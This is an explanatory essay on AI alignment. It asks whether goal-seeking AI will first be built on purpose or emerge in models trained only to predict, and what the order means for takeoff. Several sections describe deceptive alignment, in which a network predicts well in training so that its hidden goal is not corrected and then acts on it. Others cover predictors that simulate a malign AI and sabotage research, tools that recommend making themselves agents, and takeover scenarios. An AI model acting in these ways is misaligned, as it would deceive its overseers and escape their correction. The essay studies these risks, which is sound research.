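# AI built to pursue goals or goal-seeking that emerges in predictive models: which comes first, and what the order means for takeoff

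## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Other AI programs have a goal from the start, such as a chess program that looks for winning moves. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals, because a capable system with the wrong goal could work against the people who built it and resist their attempts to correct it. It therefore matters whether the first capable goal-seeking system is one that developers build on purpose or one that emerges unplanned in a model they trained only to predict.

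In December 2021, a writer who goes by the name orthonormal posted a short argument about which kind of goal-seeking AI will come first on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. He argued that someone will always be building AI that pursues goals directly, and that these projects will succeed first because goal-seeking that arises by accident inside a predictor like GPT will need so much hardware. If he is right, the order also affects how much time people would have to notice trouble and respond between the first broadly capable systems and a catastrophe.

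### From a forum post to an argument about order

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out, orthonormal published a LessWrong post called "Developmental Stages of GPTs". OpenAI had built GPT-3 on the same general plan as GPT-2, only much larger, and it could do many things GPT-2 could not. orthonormal argued that scaling GPT up further might yield transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) with no further breakthrough, and that causal reasoning and planning might emerge on the way, even if nobody set out to build a planner.

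The remark he later explained comes from a text conversation on Discord in which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. MIRI lists the conversation as "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty" and dates it to 5–12 September 2021. The remark is from 8 September.

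In that part of the log, Ngo asked why strong general superintelligences should be more common, among the minds that training could produce, than other agents that score just as well. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard the training optimises. He argued that some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is to find overlapping patterns that carry over from one to the next. A search will often find such general patterns before it finds a separate trick for each subproblem. He suspected that one could not get this out of "small large amounts" of training on transformers, the network design behind GPT. He therefore suspected that GPT-N, a later model in the series, would not approach superintelligence "before the world is ended by systems that look differently", but added that he could be wrong.

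In the exchange around the remark, nobody says who would be building those other systems or estimates what either route would cost. In December 2021, orthonormal supplied the missing steps in a review comment on his own post, based on his reading of Yudkowsky.

This reading has some support elsewhere in the log. On 5 September Yudkowsky had reminded Ngo that a lot of his concern was "about what happens first", as opposed to what is possible in principle. Saying that a smallish large amount of training will not suffice also leaves open that a far larger amount might. But the reason he gave most explicitly that day was about how the system works, and had little to do with the price of hardware. He did not quite think that "Stack More Layers", his nickname for OpenAI's approach to GPT-3, was likely on its own to be the first path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly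 capable as a person). MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can search further ahead when run for longer, but GPT-3 could not simply be run at a greater search depth. Yudkowsky expected the fatal system to be one that gets more dangerous when somebody turns up a dial. His claim is about what kind of machine is dangerous, whereas orthonormal's version rests on cost and on what developers will choose to build. Yudkowsky's objection would not apply to a predictor with such a dial, whatever its training cost.

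Yudkowsky asked readers of the log not to describe anything in it as his main argument, since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, so it would also be a mistake to treat the remark as central to his thinking. He repeated the request when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drafted a summary that presented something from the log as his main argument, according to the log of their conversation.

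### Two ways to train, and the words for what comes out

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well by some measure, and the argument depends on which measure the developers pick.

In prediction training, called pretraining for language models, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts and may receive a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A program can learn Go this way by playing against itself many times and coming to favour the moves that won.

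Developers on the **indirect path** train a system only to predict, and any pursuit of goals arises as a by-product. Developers on the **direct path** optimise a system to achieve goals, either through reinforcement learning on outcomes or by writing explicit planning into the program.

The 2021 wording leaves out a **combined path**, in which developers first train a model to predict and then use reinforcement learning to make it achieve goals. The leading systems of late 2026 were built this way, so anyone testing the argument has to decide how to treat them.

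Most of the field's vocabulary for this topic comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap does none.

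Training is a search too, through the possible settings of the weights, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the **base optimiser**. The usual example is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction improves the score. The network it finds may itself run a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the one that leads to a particular outcome. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below"; the plainer term is **inner optimiser**. They apply the term to the whole network and warn against picturing a little agent inside it, though others in the debate also use the term for the part of a model that does the searching.

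The best-known illustration in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Most of the organisms it has produced, such as plants, merely follow rules of thumb that worked in the past. Human brains also make plans, and they do so for ends of their own, as when people decide not to have children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimiser and the brain is the inner one. The paper presents the analogy as evocative and says it probably would not survive intense scrutiny.

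Inner optimisers are worrying because programmers choose the training objective but not the objective that the trained network ends up with. Suppose, as in the paper's toy case, that a program learns to solve mazes and earns a reward for reaching the door, and that every door in training is red. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things will earn the same reward, so their training scores won't show which is which. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second network will navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network pseudo-aligned.

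In the debate about order, an **outer optimiser** is a system that people deliberately build to pursue goals. A small example is TreeQN, a program that learns from reward and has a built-in search through a tree of possible future states. Hubinger and colleagues discuss TreeQN and remark that a more ordinary network might learn a similar search without anyone designing it in. That network would be an inner optimiser.

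When orthonormal argues that outer optimisers will come first, he means goal-directed systems built on purpose. The name is unfortunate, because a reader who knows the 2019 paper will naturally take it to mean the training process, which lies outside the inner optimiser. It never means that in this debate, and both paths use gradient descent anyway. The paper also uses "outer alignment" to mean making the training objective match what the programmers want, and "inner alignment" to mean making the network's own objective match the training objective.

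"Outer" and "inner", as the debate uses them, can also overlap. If a company uses reinforcement learning to make a model win at business negotiations, and the model comes to search through possible plans internally, it is an outer optimiser because its makers intended it to pursue a goal and an inner one because of its structure. Such a case isn't unusual. Hubinger and colleagues draw their concrete examples of learned search from reinforcement learning, and say only that the same thing might in principle happen in any sufficiently expressive learned system. For the question of which comes first, it is therefore more useful to classify systems by what their developers were training for.

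### Goal-directedness comes in degrees

Ngo said that the ability to reason about how to affect the world in order to reach a goal comes in degrees, and that how much of it a system has might depend on its training data. He imagined a system that had learned to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might be very good at these but lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because its training had never required a longer memory.

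Yudkowsky answered that the amount of goal-pursuit matters less than the machinery needed for any at all. He compared it to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million. But he also thought goal-pursuit could be partial. He said humans contain fragments of it, and gave a cat as another example. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments occur throughout its brain and affect its later behaviour. It might be hard to find a part of the brain that searches for mouse-catching movements, but the whole cat still reaches the mouse from many different starting points.

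The cat is hard to classify under the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Someone who can observe only a system's behaviour, as is usually the case with a large neural network, may be unable to tell whether it meets the definition.

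Researchers also disagree about how AI systems become more goal-seeking. Shah expected the systems' shallow rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amount to real planning. He understood Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change from a collection of such rules to something that plans. If Shah is right, there may be no clear point at which goal-seeking arrives, and we can't say which path reaches it first until we specify how much goal-seeking counts.

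One workable choice is to count goal-seeking only when there is enough of it to do great harm. The **danger threshold** of a path is the level of effective compute at which a system on that path could cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computation needed for a given result counts as much as doubling the hardware. A predictor could show traces of planning for years and remain well short of its threshold. For orthonormal's argument to hold, some direct project must cross its threshold before any predictor crosses the one for the indirect path.

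### Takeoff and the interval

**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. MIRI's index page for the same set of conversations summarises the standard disagreement about takeoff speed. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued for a soft takeoff. He thought GPT-3 was already, in essence, the technology for AGI, and that steady scaling over the coming decades would increase its impact gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff. He thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably come as a surprise and lead very quickly to systems that could save or destroy the world.

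**The interval** is the time between the first broadly capable systems and a catastrophe or an irreversible loss of human control. It is easily confused with takeoff, which is the growth in what AI can do. AI might quickly move far past human level without causing a catastrophe if its developers got its goals right, and a catastrophe might happen early in a slow takeoff.

Yudkowsky roughly estimated the length of two periods relevant to the interval. He mostly expected the world to spend less than five years in a phase of "weirdly ~human AGI" before reaching systems that would destroy the world if somebody turned them up. He also thought that once AGI was possible and could scale to dangerous levels, only a very few actors would have it for, at best, three months to two years. He did not derive either figure from data, and he introduced the five years with "say, to put numbers on things".

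Estimates like these also depend on when the interval starts. Someone who counted GPT-3 as broadly capable would start it in 2020, but in Yudkowsky's view in 2021 it had not yet started. The two could agree on the date of a catastrophe and still differ by years on the length of the interval.

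## Why goal-directed projects might come first

orthonormal gave two reasons for expecting the direct path to win. Somebody is always working on it, and goal-seeking that emerges by accident needs much more hardware. Other writers have made arguments that add two more reasons, one about what long tasks require and one about what developers can do with a good predictor. Set out in full, the case has four premises:

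1. Someone will always be building goal-directed AI, because it is worth more than AI that only gives information.
2. Skill at long tasks comes together with the pursuit of goals, so a developer who trains for the skill also gets the pursuit.
3. An inner optimiser that emerges by accident takes more compute than a deliberately built system, because training for prediction does not ask for one.
4. Developers can turn any good predictor into part of a goal-directed system, so progress on the indirect path also shortens the direct one.

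The conclusion is that some direct project will cross its danger threshold before any pure predictor crosses its own. Premises 1 and 2 are about what developers will try to build, but demand alone doesn't show that they will succeed soon. That part of the argument depends on premises 3 and 4, which are about cost.

### The demand for agents

The essayist Gwern argues at length for the first premise in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which responds to a proposal to do without agents altogether. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had apparently introduced the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. According to Karnofsky, most software calculates which action would score best on some measure, then displays the result for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps, for example, ranks the routes, and the user does the driving. An agent makes the same kind of calculation but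 then carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought that AGI could also run as a tool, and that it would be far safer that way.

Gwern thinks this arrangement is unstable, partly for economic reasons, because people slow a process down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system needs for a decision, better software can at most double the system's speed, while a rival without an overseer doesn't have that limit.

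People also make mistakes that the software would not. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by mostly choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding games. Supervision is also hard to scale up. The US Air Force, for example, has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

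Goal-directed projects might also come first because an agent can take account of what its outputs lead to. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning, and the work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. She said the new system could lead users to new content, while the old one recommended what they already knew. Customers also mostly want outcomes. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and would be happy not to drive.

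These examples come mainly from narrow jobs with quick, measurable results, where removing the human becomes profitable soonest. In work where mistakes are rare but very expensive, a human check costs little compared with a mistake. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, and his reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he describes as arguing that narrow tools will still win economically. But the premise can hold even if agents don't take over the market, as long as one capable developer finds them worth building. How much money that developer has could still decide who finishes first.

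The essay's other reasons concern intelligence. Gwern argues that a system that learns to choose actions will also get better at prediction, and he lists choices a neural network could make. While computing an answer, it can choose which parts of the input to attend to, how long to keep computing and when to consult a memory. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how far to adjust the weights. It can also ask for new data. On a simple problem, such as finding the cut-off point on a line, a learner given random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to ε. A learner that picks its own examples can keep halving the remaining stretch of line, so it needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is very roughly a thousand examples against ten.

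A learning system can search for better network designs, which researchers otherwise find by trial and error. It can also act in an environment and learn from what happens. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that were not in the human games.

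Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always be a tool by only answering questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The essay's argument about intelligence gives weaker support than its economic argument to the view that goal-directed projects come first. Attention is the core of the transformer, so GPT had that advantage even though it was trained only to predict, and a system that picks its own training examples may still have no aim beyond better predictions. The proof compares the best agent with the best tool, however many resources each needs, but order depends on which reaches a given level first. Gwern writes that agents' computing requirements in training "can be much higher", although he expects them to perform better in the end. Someone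 could agree that agents will eventually perform better and still expect a predictor to become dangerous first.

### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggests in *Tools want to become agents* that a capable AI tool would tend to recommend turning it into an agent. Suppose a user asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have, which include money, energy, influence and the tool itself. The tool may well be the most effective of these. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better the plan. The recommendation might not be explicit. Conversion could be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, so that the tool in effect acts through them.

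One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The reply in the thread was that stopping a calculation is different from limiting the effects of its result. A tool could stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that makes it into an agent. The objector was not persuaded and replied that Google Maps does not send you to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells. Other readers asked where tools end and agents begin. They considered a robot vacuum cleaner, a thermostat and a driverless car, and came closest to agreeing that the two ideas are clear at the extremes and unclear in between.

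The main weakness of Armstrong's argument on the question of order is that it starts with a tool that can already rank plans for the whole world, including the tool itself. By then somebody has built something very capable, and the race may be nearly over. The argument also requires a person to read the plan and decide to follow it. One commenter asked a more practical question about how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step "seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change could happen much earlier, with quite weak tools, and it doesn't depend on the tool recommending anything.

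### Long tasks and the pursuit of goals

Developers might also build a goal-seeking system without meaning to. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a system that can succeed at long projects will also pursue goals.

Soares uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it gets there however its opponent moves. He argues that a long task, such as a large engineering project of a new kind, brings repeated surprises, and a system that switched targets after each one would rarely finish. A system that finishes reliably has to keep returning to its target, which is what wanting means here. Soares concedes that this is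 close to a tautology and calls the post "vague". He also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that this target need not be the one the system's developers trained it on.

A later reviewer of the post observed that when a language model makes no great effort to pursue long-term goals by itself, this relieves people who worry about AI risk but disappoints investors who hoped for an AI that could found and run a company. The reviewer added that many people are working to make models pursue such goals.

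Commenters complained that the claim was hard to test. One predicted that AI systems would be able to write good novels while staying about as tool-like as GPT-4, and asked those who disagreed for their own predictions. Another replied that nobody had defined "tool-like", and that the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define it. One proposed definition was that a tool has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. A calculator meets this definition even if it is part of a larger system that doesn't. The definition is helpful, but applying it to a large neural network requires a way to find out what the network would prefer under instructions nobody has tried.

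Others accepted the behaviour but disputed what follows from it. If a system works round obstacles to whatever you ask for, you can change its goal by changing the request, and the usual arguments about AI risk assume that people can't do that. A developer might also avoid rewarding long-run results. A person could rate each hour of the system's work by how sensible it looked as a step towards a six-month objective, and the system might then learn to take sensible-looking steps without adopting the objective as its own goal. Defenders of the claim answered that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan, so a system has to keep reasoning as events unfold, and this repeated reasoning steers it towards the outcome. That seems right about the model, software and user taken together, but it doesn't establish that the model has any lasting goal of its own.

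Deciding which comes first requires less than this. A developer who trains a system to finish long projects is optimising it to achieve goals, which by definition puts the developer on the direct path, even if the company describes its product as a helpful tool. The argument from long tasks therefore adds many ordinary commercial projects to the few whose developers set out to build an agent. It does not show how much compute any of them will need.

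### Whether accidental goal-seeking costs more

orthonormal's version depends most on the claim that goal-seeking takes more compute when nobody trains for it. The reasoning is about what training selects. If developers reward a system for winning, any bit of planning that helps it win raises its score, and training strengthens that planning. If they train a model to predict text, planning raises the score only where it helps with the next token, and for many tokens it is no help at all. A predictor should then need more training to acquire the same ability.

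Nobody knows how to prove that an inner optimiser must be more complex than an ordinary predictor. It might seem more complex because it needs a goal and some way of planning as well as a model of the world, while a predictor needs only the model. Training that favours simple models should then find the predictor first. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls this kind of claim "exactly wrong". If anybody could put such a lower bound on an inner optimiser's complexity, he writes, there would be no inner alignment problem, because developers could simply choose the simplest model that fitted their data.

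Demski looks first at description length, which is the length of the shortest program that would do what the model does. When the data come from a world with people in it, a predictor already has to represent goals and planning to predict what people do. An inner optimiser can reuse those parts, so its goals and planning may add hardly anything to its length. A short piece of added code might also turn any harmless model into a treacherous one, in which case harmless and harmful models would never differ much in length.

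He then asks whether running time could do better, since planning takes time. A table with an entry for every possible input, which might seem the fastest way to answer a question, grows exponentially with the length of the input. For inputs of 100 binary digits, it would need 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. Much of textbook AI consists of methods that get useful results with far less computation than that. Demski therefore expects that a preference for the smallest circuits would favour sophisticated algorithms over the table.

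Combining the two measures does not help much either. Levin complexity adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so a program that takes twice as long pays a penalty of one bit:

Levin complexity = length + log₂(running time)

A heavier penalty on time than this, if strict enough to exclude humanlike thought, would also exclude nearly everything else. Demski points out that a human brain has the same maximum processing power available for each successive output, so the total time grows only in proportion to the amount of output. Any program that produces that much output takes at least that long, up to a constant factor.

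These points defeat a proof of orthonormal's claim, but the claim could still be true. Demski asks how complex the finished model has to be, while orthonormal's claim is about how much training it takes to find that model. Gradient descent might need an enormous amount of training to find even a short program. Demski argues that we have little idea when inner optimisers arise, not that predictors will acquire them with little training. He mentions GPT because someone had told him that networks trained only to predict were exempt.

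The LessWrong post *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* gives a reason to expect some search in any system that faces hard enough problems. A player can master tic-tac-toe with a few rules of thumb and no looking ahead. As the setting becomes more complex, searching for a way to reach a goal will generally beat rules of thumb, unless the search takes too much computation. In practice, a mixture of the two works best. If so, a predictor might start to search once it is large enough to do so and its data are hard enough that searching improves its predictions. That fits orthonormal's picture of goal-seeking that arrives late and at great expense, but the post doesn't estimate the expense.

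The amount of training the direct path requires is also uncertain. Training on reward encourages goal-seeking, but a system may earn reward so rarely that it learns almost nothing. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm that moves at random. It would probably never grip anything successfully, because gripping takes a long sequence of precise motions. An agent has to get close to success before it can improve, and in some video games an agent that explores mostly at random hardly benefits from being an agent. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

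So the third premise may well be false for a developer who starts from nothing. It is much more plausible for a developer who starts with a system that already knows a lot about the world, which training on prediction can produce.

### Predictors as parts of agents

Karnofsky's description of a tool also shows how little separates it from an agent. If the calculation is a separate step, a programmer can replace the step that displays the answer with one that acts on it. A text predictor is a little further from being an agent, because it estimates what comes next and doesn't rank actions. But if someone gives it the beginning of a document in which a competent planner works towards a goal, its continuation will include the planner's next step. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a post about this property of GPT, which does not seem to pursue goals overall but will behave in goal-directed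 ways under the right conditions. Gwern thought the danger of tools containing planners was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

Developers can build on this by writing a scaffold that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Or they can take the combined path and continue training the model with reinforcement learning, much as AlphaGo's developers did after it had learned to predict human moves. Either way, the result is an outer optimiser, because its developers intend it to pursue a goal.

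The strongest of the four premises is that better predictors make better parts for agents, so people who think they are only improving prediction are also helping those who build agents. This premise does not depend on any theory of when inner optimisers arise, or on a forecast of what developers will invent. It also remains true if goal-seeking easily arises by accident.

What it guarantees is more limited than it may seem. Let *P* be the effective compute at which a pure predictor becomes dangerous by accident, and let *c* be the extra compute needed to convert a predictor of that size into part of an agent. If conversion leaves the predictor's abilities intact, a direct project can build a dangerous system with no more than *P* + *c*. In other words, if *D* is the danger threshold for converted predictors,

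*D* ≤ *P* + *c*

When *c* is small, the direct path can't be far behind, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it comes first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a predictor becomes dangerous at 100 units of compute and that converting it takes 5 more. The inequality ensures only that a direct project can succeed by 105 units, after the predictor is already dangerous. The direct project comes first only if a smaller predictor becomes dangerous once somebody converts it. If 60 units of prediction and 5 of conversion are enough, the direct project succeeds at 65 units, well before the predictor reaches 100. Whether they are enough depends on how much goal-seeking the conversion adds that the predictor would otherwise have acquired much later, which is again the question of whether accidental goal-seeking takes more compute than deliberate goal-seeking.

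The inequality also assumes that somebody with access to the predictor wants to convert it into a goal-directed system. The company that trained it can always do so, and outsiders can if the company publishes the weights. Outsiders who can only exchange text with the model can still write a scaffold for it. The direct path is therefore unlikely to fall far behind just because nobody works on it.

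### Could developers agree to stay with predictors?

Developers could in principle keep humans in the loop and decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, despite the economic pressure. A review of Soares's post lists this as one of three ways to avoid the danger. The other two are giving systems a strong enough desire to act with integrity and designing their goals so that treachery never looks attractive to them.

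In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describe a detailed version of this idea, which they call Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep explicit track of their uncertainty. The system would try to explain what people write and do, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety research, and it could also serve as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by other AI agents.

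Bengio and colleagues expect that some people may build agents despite the risks, and they want a guardrail against those agents. That expectation is compatible with the first premise, which requires only one serious developer to build an agent. An agreement not to build agents would have to bind everyone with enough compute, and anyone who broke it would gain the advantages in speed and scale that Gwern describes.

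Critics of tool AI had raised other difficulties that also apply to Scientist AI. People may check a system less once it has usually been right. Gwern also relays a warning that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most. A system that gives honest, well-calibrated answers would also be an excellent part for an agent, since a short program could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then take that action. Its owners would have to prevent this by controlling who can use it and for what.

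Even if developers agreed to build only predictive systems, goal-seeking could still emerge. A system that explains human behaviour has to represent human goals, so Demski's point about reusing those representations applies to it too, and nobody can yet prove that no inner optimiser will arise. Bengio and colleagues design their system to avoid this, and they may succeed. But if every developer kept to prediction and the design failed, the first goal-seeking system would come from the indirect path. That would make orthonormal's prediction false and leave people facing goal-seeking that nobody had intended.

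### What would make the argument fail

The direct path might need an idea that nobody has, in which case people would work on it, as the first premise claims, but get stuck. Suppose that staying on course through months of work requires a method that researchers can't design and that reward is too rare to teach. A large enough predictor might learn the method from records of people who had finished such work, and pursue a goal of its own before anyone understood how. For this to happen, converted predictors would also have to lack the method. An obstacle that stopped only reinforcement learning from scratch would not be enough, because a direct project could avoid it by starting from a predictor.

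Accidental goal-seeking could also come first if predictors get far more compute than direct projects, even if it takes more compute to produce than deliberate goal-seeking. If it takes ten times the effective compute, and the largest predictor gets a hundred times the compute of the largest direct project, goal-seeking would emerge in the predictor first. But a direct project that starts by converting the largest predictor inherits all the compute used to train it, which removes most of this advantage. A big difference in compute would therefore matter only if something kept people from converting the largest models. A company might keep its best predictor to itself and train it only on prediction, or conversion might take nearly as much compute as the original training.

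## How a model trained only to predict could come to pursue goals

Writers have proposed four ways a company's largest model could come to pursue goals even if the company trains it only to predict and never converts it into an agent. First, if searching for good plans improves the model's predictions, training would teach it to search. Second, it might predict a person with goals so well that its output does what that person would do. Third, it might do the same for another AI system that has bad goals. Fourth, it might have to choose what to think about to predict well, and those choices might come to serve a goal other than prediction.

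### Search that improves prediction

Some text is hard to predict without solving a problem. In a chess book, the words after "White can force mate in three moves" will probably name a particular move. A model that has found the mate will give that move a higher probability than a model that has only learned which moves are common. Training on enough chess books, proofs and computer programs might build a general ability to search for ways to reach a goal.

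One reason to doubt this is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, which leaves little room for a deep search before any one word. Another is that the search would only serve prediction. A model that looks for White's winning move in order to predict the text of a chess book isn't trying to win a game, and the move has no further use once the model has predicted the word.

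The search would become dangerous only if it served a lasting aim. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that introduced the term mesa-optimiser, describes one way this could happen, which it calls deceptive alignment. Training might happen to produce a network that has a long-term goal and knows it is in training. If the network predicts badly, gradient descent will change its weights, and perhaps its goal with them. It therefore has a reason to predict well until training ends and then act on its goal. Its training scores would look just like those of an honest predictor.

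In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply to this argument and five others. They discuss imitation learners, which are models trained to predict what a human would do next, such as models of human-written text. They point out that the 2019 paper takes its examples of deceptive alignment from reinforcement learning, so applying the idea to a predictor requires a new argument. They reconstruct one and make two objections to it.

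The network in this story has to believe it is part of a computer on Earth that will still exist after the next weight update. Cohen and Hutter see nothing in prediction training that would produce such a belief. An inner searcher affects the training score only through the prediction it helps compute. It could treat that computation as its whole environment, which ends when the network outputs the prediction.

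Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that training would gradually remove the searcher. To predict well, a deceptive network needs one part that works out what a human would do. It needs another part that decides whether to pass that answer on. Throughout training, the second part always has to pass the answer on, which requires no computation. Gradient descent should therefore replace this part with a constant, or reuse its weights for something that improves predictions. The searcher can't prevent this through its choice of action, because only one action is acceptable, and the weight update after that action will almost never be exactly zero.

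The two parts might also share weights, in which case improving the imitation could preserve some of the deciding part. Cohen and Hutter still expect the deciding part to fade. They compare the model to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its developers keep training it only on pictures, it will gradually lose its skill with recordings.

Cohen and Hutter admit that their objection is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how future networks are built. Demski's point about reuse also limits it. A predictor needs planning machinery to predict people who plan, so training favors keeping that machinery working, but it does not similarly favor keeping a hidden goal that never affects the predictions. The objection is therefore more convincing about the goal than about the ability to pursue one.

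### Predicting a person who has goals

A predictor that continues a planner's document with the planner's next step behaves in a goal-directed way without any goal of its own. For example, given the start of a salesman's email to a reluctant customer, a good predictor will continue it with more persuasion.

This kind of goal-seeking lasts only as long as the prompt supports the character. If the next prompt is half a recipe, the model will complete the recipe without trying to sell anything. The character's abilities are also limited, because the model is predicting what a person would do.

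Cohen and Hutter base their general argument for safety on this limit. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would use it to cause or allow human extinction. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, so better training should make this outcome less likely. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite should carefully explain how the imitation would fail.

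David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "accomplish this task" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish this task as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might learn the first idea and pursue tasks with inhuman thoroughness. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result, and that a model capable of the takeover should be able to tell the two apart. They also argue that it would be strange to explain a large dataset by supposing that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few.

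Gwern explored a different failure in a 2022 short story, which he considered plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, a model starts treating its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continues the story until the AI has taken over. They respond that a model would rarely interpret its output this way unless the prompt set up such a story. Even then, it would be predicting what a human author would write, and human authors do not know how to take over the world, so the text might describe a takeover but would not contain a plan that works in reality.

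Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain that kind of reasoning. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model uses the result to predict text, not to act. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what each action does, and it returns a plan. If the routine works out which emails a character should send to get some computers manufactured, the model uses that plan to predict the next words without sending any emails.

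However, a programmer can use a scaffold to connect the model to an email account and send the emails it predicts. This supplies the step that Cohen and Hutter find missing, but it also moves the system onto the direct path, where people build AI to pursue goals. Predicting people with goals therefore does more to make a model easy to convert into a goal-seeking system than to make it dangerous without that conversion.

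### Predicting another AI

A model might predict agents other than the people in its training text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a model that works exactly as intended but predicts the output of a malign AI. They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a set of cameras will record, where the "cameras" are the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and then to training data.

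A model treats its prompt as recorded text. It infers what sort of world would probably have produced that text, then predicts what would come next in such a world. It can also infer earlier conditions from later events. If the prompt reports that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model should infer that the treasure is already there.

This makes it hard to control who the model is predicting, since the user can specify only what the camera shows and not the facts behind it. Suppose researchers want to solve a difficult problem and prompt the model with the title of a brilliant paper dated several years from now. The model has to infer who wrote it. If AI systems are by then the most likely authors of such work, the model may predict what an AI would write. If it expects that AI to be malign, the predicted paper could contain subtle sabotage, and the researchers might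 never learn that they had asked for a hostile system's work.

Apart from this problem, Hubinger and colleagues are fairly optimistic about predictors. They assume a pure predictor is myopic, meaning it makes each output as accurate a prediction as it can and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its accuracy, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They also think prediction is the easiest objective to instil in a network, because it is so simple. Their main remedy is to choose prompts that lead the model to predict humans.

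To cause harm, the model must assign a high probability to a malign AI being the author, and it must predict that AI well enough for the result to be dangerous. A model of human ability can't produce a superintelligent plan just because it is predicting a superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues still wouldn't trust such a model, just as they wouldn't trust a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. They are also unsure whether a model trained only on past text can make sensible predictions about future text. Their assumption that the model is myopic may also be false. They list other ways a capable language model might work internally, including as a loose collection of rules of thumb or as a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

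Paul Christiano described a stranger version in 2016, in which the malign intelligence is part of the predictor's hypothesis about where its data come from. Intelligent beings somewhere might broadcast data like ours in the hope that someone's predictor is simulating them. If the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, the beings can influence our world by broadcasting wrong data at a few well-chosen moments. Christiano thought only that this might be correct.

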